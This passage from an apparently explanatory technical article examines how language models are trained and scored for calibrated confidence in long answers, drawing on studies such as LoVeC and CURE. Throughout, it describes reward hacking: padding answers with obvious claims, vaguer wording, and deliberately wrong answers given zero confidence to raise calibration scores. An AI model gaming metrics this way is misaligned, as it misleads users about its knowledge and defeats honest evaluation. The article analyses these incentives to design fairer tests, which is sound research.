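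Padding and vagueness matter most when a developer trains a model on the score, because training reinforces whatever raises it. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to fill biographies with obvious facts. This raised the share of claims that FActScore counted as supported from 54% to 83%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82% after similar training. If a tester gave every unhedged claim a confidence of 1, Mistral's ECE would fall from 0.46 to 0.17. The researchers deliberately taught these models to write obvious facts, so the result doesn't show that a model would learn to do so by itself.

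Experiments with short questions provide evidence that models learn such shortcuts. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained small models to give an answer and a confidence. When the reward was only a Brier or log score, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell to almost zero. The best possible Brier score requires certainty, and it is much easier to be certain that an answer is wrong than that it is right. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

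The obvious repair is to reward correct answers too. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the developer subtracts $k$ times the squared error of the confidence. A model with a chance $p$ of being right, which states that chance honestly, expects

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

With $k = 1$ this equals $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model always gains by giving its best answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this reward favours both accuracy and calibration. On questions that require combining several documents, training with this reward gave an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% and 63.0%).

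With $k = 2$ the expected reward is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5. On hard questions, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 therefore earns a higher reward than an honest attempt. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training with this reward gave lower accuracy than training for correctness alone, 53% instead of 63% on easy questions and 10% instead of 21% on hard ones.

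The proof for $k = 1$ covers one answer to one question. In a long answer, the model also chooses which claims to make. If the reward is the average of $p^2$ over the claims, the model gains by dropping doubtful claims and adding easy ones. If the reward is the sum, every extra claim with any chance of being true increases it. Either way, something other than the reward has to determine what the answer must cover.

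### LoVeC: the model's own text and fixed text

*LoVeC* trains models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence, rather than each claim. A judge rates each sentence's factuality on the same scale, which allows for sentences that are partly true. The paper compares two training methods, GRPO and DPO. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with the highest rewards. DPO learns from pairs of answers, which here contain the same sentences but different confidences: one answer uses the judge's ratings and the other uses random wrong numbers.

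The GRPO reward is a stretched version of the log score, averaged over the sentences, plus a small bonus for factuality. According to the published code, a true sentence with a confidence of 10 earns 33.1, and a false one with a confidence of 0 earns 31.6. A sentence equally likely to be entirely true or entirely false earns an average of only 27.7 with an honest confidence of 5. The model could therefore, in principle, increase its reward by replacing doubtful sentences with obvious falsehoods rated 0.

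The researchers found no sign of reward hacking. After GRPO training, Llama 3 8B's answers averaged 131 words, down from 134, and their mean factuality was 0.73, up from 0.72. These results rule out a large shift towards falsehoods, and probably one towards very easy sentences, which would have raised factuality. A small shift towards vaguer wording could still have gone unnoticed.

*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) also bases its reward on the log score, with a confidence for each sentence of a report. Its stated aim is to improve the calibration, not the reports, so a tester needs to know whether the confidences improved or the sentences changed.

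*LoVeC* separates these possibilities with two test settings. In "free-form tagging", the trained model writes an answer and adds its confidences as it goes. In "iterative tagging", the untrained model writes the answer first, and the trained model only adds a confidence to each sentence in turn. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. ECE-M is the calibration error for graded correctness described earlier, and the rank correlation measures how well the order of the confidences matches that of the factuality ratings.

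| Data set | Training | ECE-M, fixed text | ECE-M, own text | Rank correlation, fixed text | Rank correlation, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallu | GRPO | 0.025 | 0.082 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| WildHallu | DPO | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Biographies | GRPO | 0.042 | 0.111 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Biographies | DPO | 0.073 | 0.061 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| PopQA | GRPO | 0.062 | 0.051 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
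| PopQA | DPO | 0.017 | 0.040 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

On WildHallu and the biographies, GRPO is better calibrated than DPO on fixed text, but DPO is better calibrated when each model rates its own text. With fixed text, both models rate the same sentences, so the difference must come from their confidences. With their own text, it could come from the confidences, the sentences or both. The biographies cover only 183 people, so some of the difference there may also be due to chance.

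Even when the text is fixed, results can still depend on whether the model sees the confidences it gave to earlier sentences, as it does in the standard setting. Hiding them raised the GRPO model's ECE-M on WildHallu from 0.025 to 0.044 and lowered its rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.43. All the models in a comparison therefore need the same instructions and the same view of the earlier text.

### CURE: claims listed before the answer

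The training method by Liu and Wang, called CURE, has the model list its claims with confidences before it writes the final answer. The final answer then uses only the claims with a confidence of at least 0.8. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in three stages:

1. **Format.** The model learns to produce the list from 2,987 examples, in which a larger model had revised the confidences to fit automatic fact-checks. Reinforcement learning then rewards lists that are relevant, verifiable and consistent with the model's reasoning.
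2. **Calibration.** The model learns by DPO from pairs of outputs that contain the same claims with different confidences.
3. **Factuality.** GRPO gives each true claim 0.4 points and each false claim −0.6, and adds them up. The reward affects only the words of the claims, not the confidences.

Under the third stage's reward, an extra claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. This discourages guessing, but only the relevance requirement discourages padding, because an obvious claim also adds 0.4.

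Liu and Wang also tried to reward factuality and calibration together with GRPO, but about 95% of the confidences then rose above 0.9. The sampled answers contained different claims, so their rewards differed mainly because of which claims were true, and the signal about confidence was lost. On FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to cause errors, joint training reached an AUROC of at most 0.621, compared with 0.667 for the three stages. The problem with comparing models A and B also occurs here during training, and the second stage avoids it by keeping the claims fixed.

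CURE's results vary by data set. On FactBench, the ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136 and the AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667. On LongFact, the share of true claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2% and the AUROC rose from 0.591 to 0.669. On biographies, accuracy improved, but the ECE got worse, the AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676, and the Brier score rose from 0.239 to 0.268, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would have scored.

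These figures don't isolate how training affected the confidences. For the untrained model, a separate program extracted the claims and the confidences came from token probabilities, whereas the trained model listed its own claims and stated its own confidences. Even the second stage, which used fixed pairs, changed what the model wrote, since the share of true claims on FactBench rose from 78.1% to 82.5% during that stage.

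Liu and Wang measured recall on FactRBench, which has a list of reference claims for each question, to check whether the trained model had become accurate by saying less. Recall stayed close to the untrained model's. The number of claims could still have changed, because claims outside the reference list don't affect recall.

The prompt for creating the training examples gave 20 or more claims as the ideal and included an example answer about the 1886 Haymarket riot in Chicago. That answer assigns a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before the riot, and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. Only the vaguer claim appears in the final text. Choosing the vaguer claim is sensible when a writer is unsure of the number, but it could also improve the ECE in the way shown above.

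### Making the comparison fairer

Giving every answer equal weight does not help with models A and B. B added ten easy claims to every answer, so its ECE would still be 0.05.

A tester can filter out the easy claims instead. The Core method by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only bland facts, such as that the subject is a person. It then selects claims so that none implies another and their total weight is as high as possible. With this filter, Mistral's score for obvious biographies dropped from 83% to 36%, below the 50% for its normal ones. But a filter cannot restore claims that a model left out, and this one relies on another model to estimate how surprising each claim is.

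Forecasting tournaments face a similar problem when people choose which events to forecast. *An IRT forecasting model* proposes jointly estimating each event's difficulty and each forecaster's expertise. ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for difficulty because its human and AI forecasters answered different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that this is an extrapolation, not a direct comparison, though the company has a stake in the result because the human forecasters are its own. Claims pose a more basic problem because a claim that only one model wrote has only one forecast. Its difficulty can't be separated from that model's forecasting skill until other models rate the claim too.

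A more direct approach is to measure coverage. A common method, described in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), sets a number $K$ of supported claims that a user would want and defines recall as the number of supported claims divided by $K$, capped at 1. The score F1@K is the harmonic mean of this recall and the share of claims that are supported. It penalises short answers but not padding. With $K = 20$, an answer with 7 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.47, and adding ten easy supported claims raises the score to 0.85.

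Testers can address this by listing the facts that each answer should include. For a biography, these might include the dates and places of birth and death. The tester scores each model's confidence only on the claims that state these facts and reports how many of the facts each model covered. This would exclude Model B's extra claims and lower the coverage of a model that wrote "France" instead of a town. However, someone has to write the lists, and claims outside them go untested. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* gives the model the claims to include, so testers don't have to guess what an ideal answer contains. Coverage is then easy to measure, but the model's confidence in a claim it has just read is weak evidence of what it learned in training.

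The cleanest way to compare models' confidences is to have them all rate the same fixed text. If A and B both rated A's 100 claims, they would both have an ECE of 0.09. But this test no longer covers the model's own writing, which is mostly what users see, and a model may judge its own sentences differently from someone else's. The GRPO results support this concern, since one model had an ECE-M of 0.025 on fixed text but 0.082 on its own text.

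Results on fixed text measure how well each model judges whether a given claim is true, so they suit someone choosing a model to check existing documents. Someone choosing a model to write answers needs the results on each model's own text, which show how far a user can trust the confidences in its answers, together with the number of claims per answer and the share of required facts covered.

A tester with enough budget can connect the two settings by having each model write answers and every model rate all of them. If one model's confidences are better on every model's text, it is the better judge of claims. If every model does better on one model's text, that text is easier to judge. The test can also show whether a model does unusually well or badly only on its own text, which neither setting can reveal alone.
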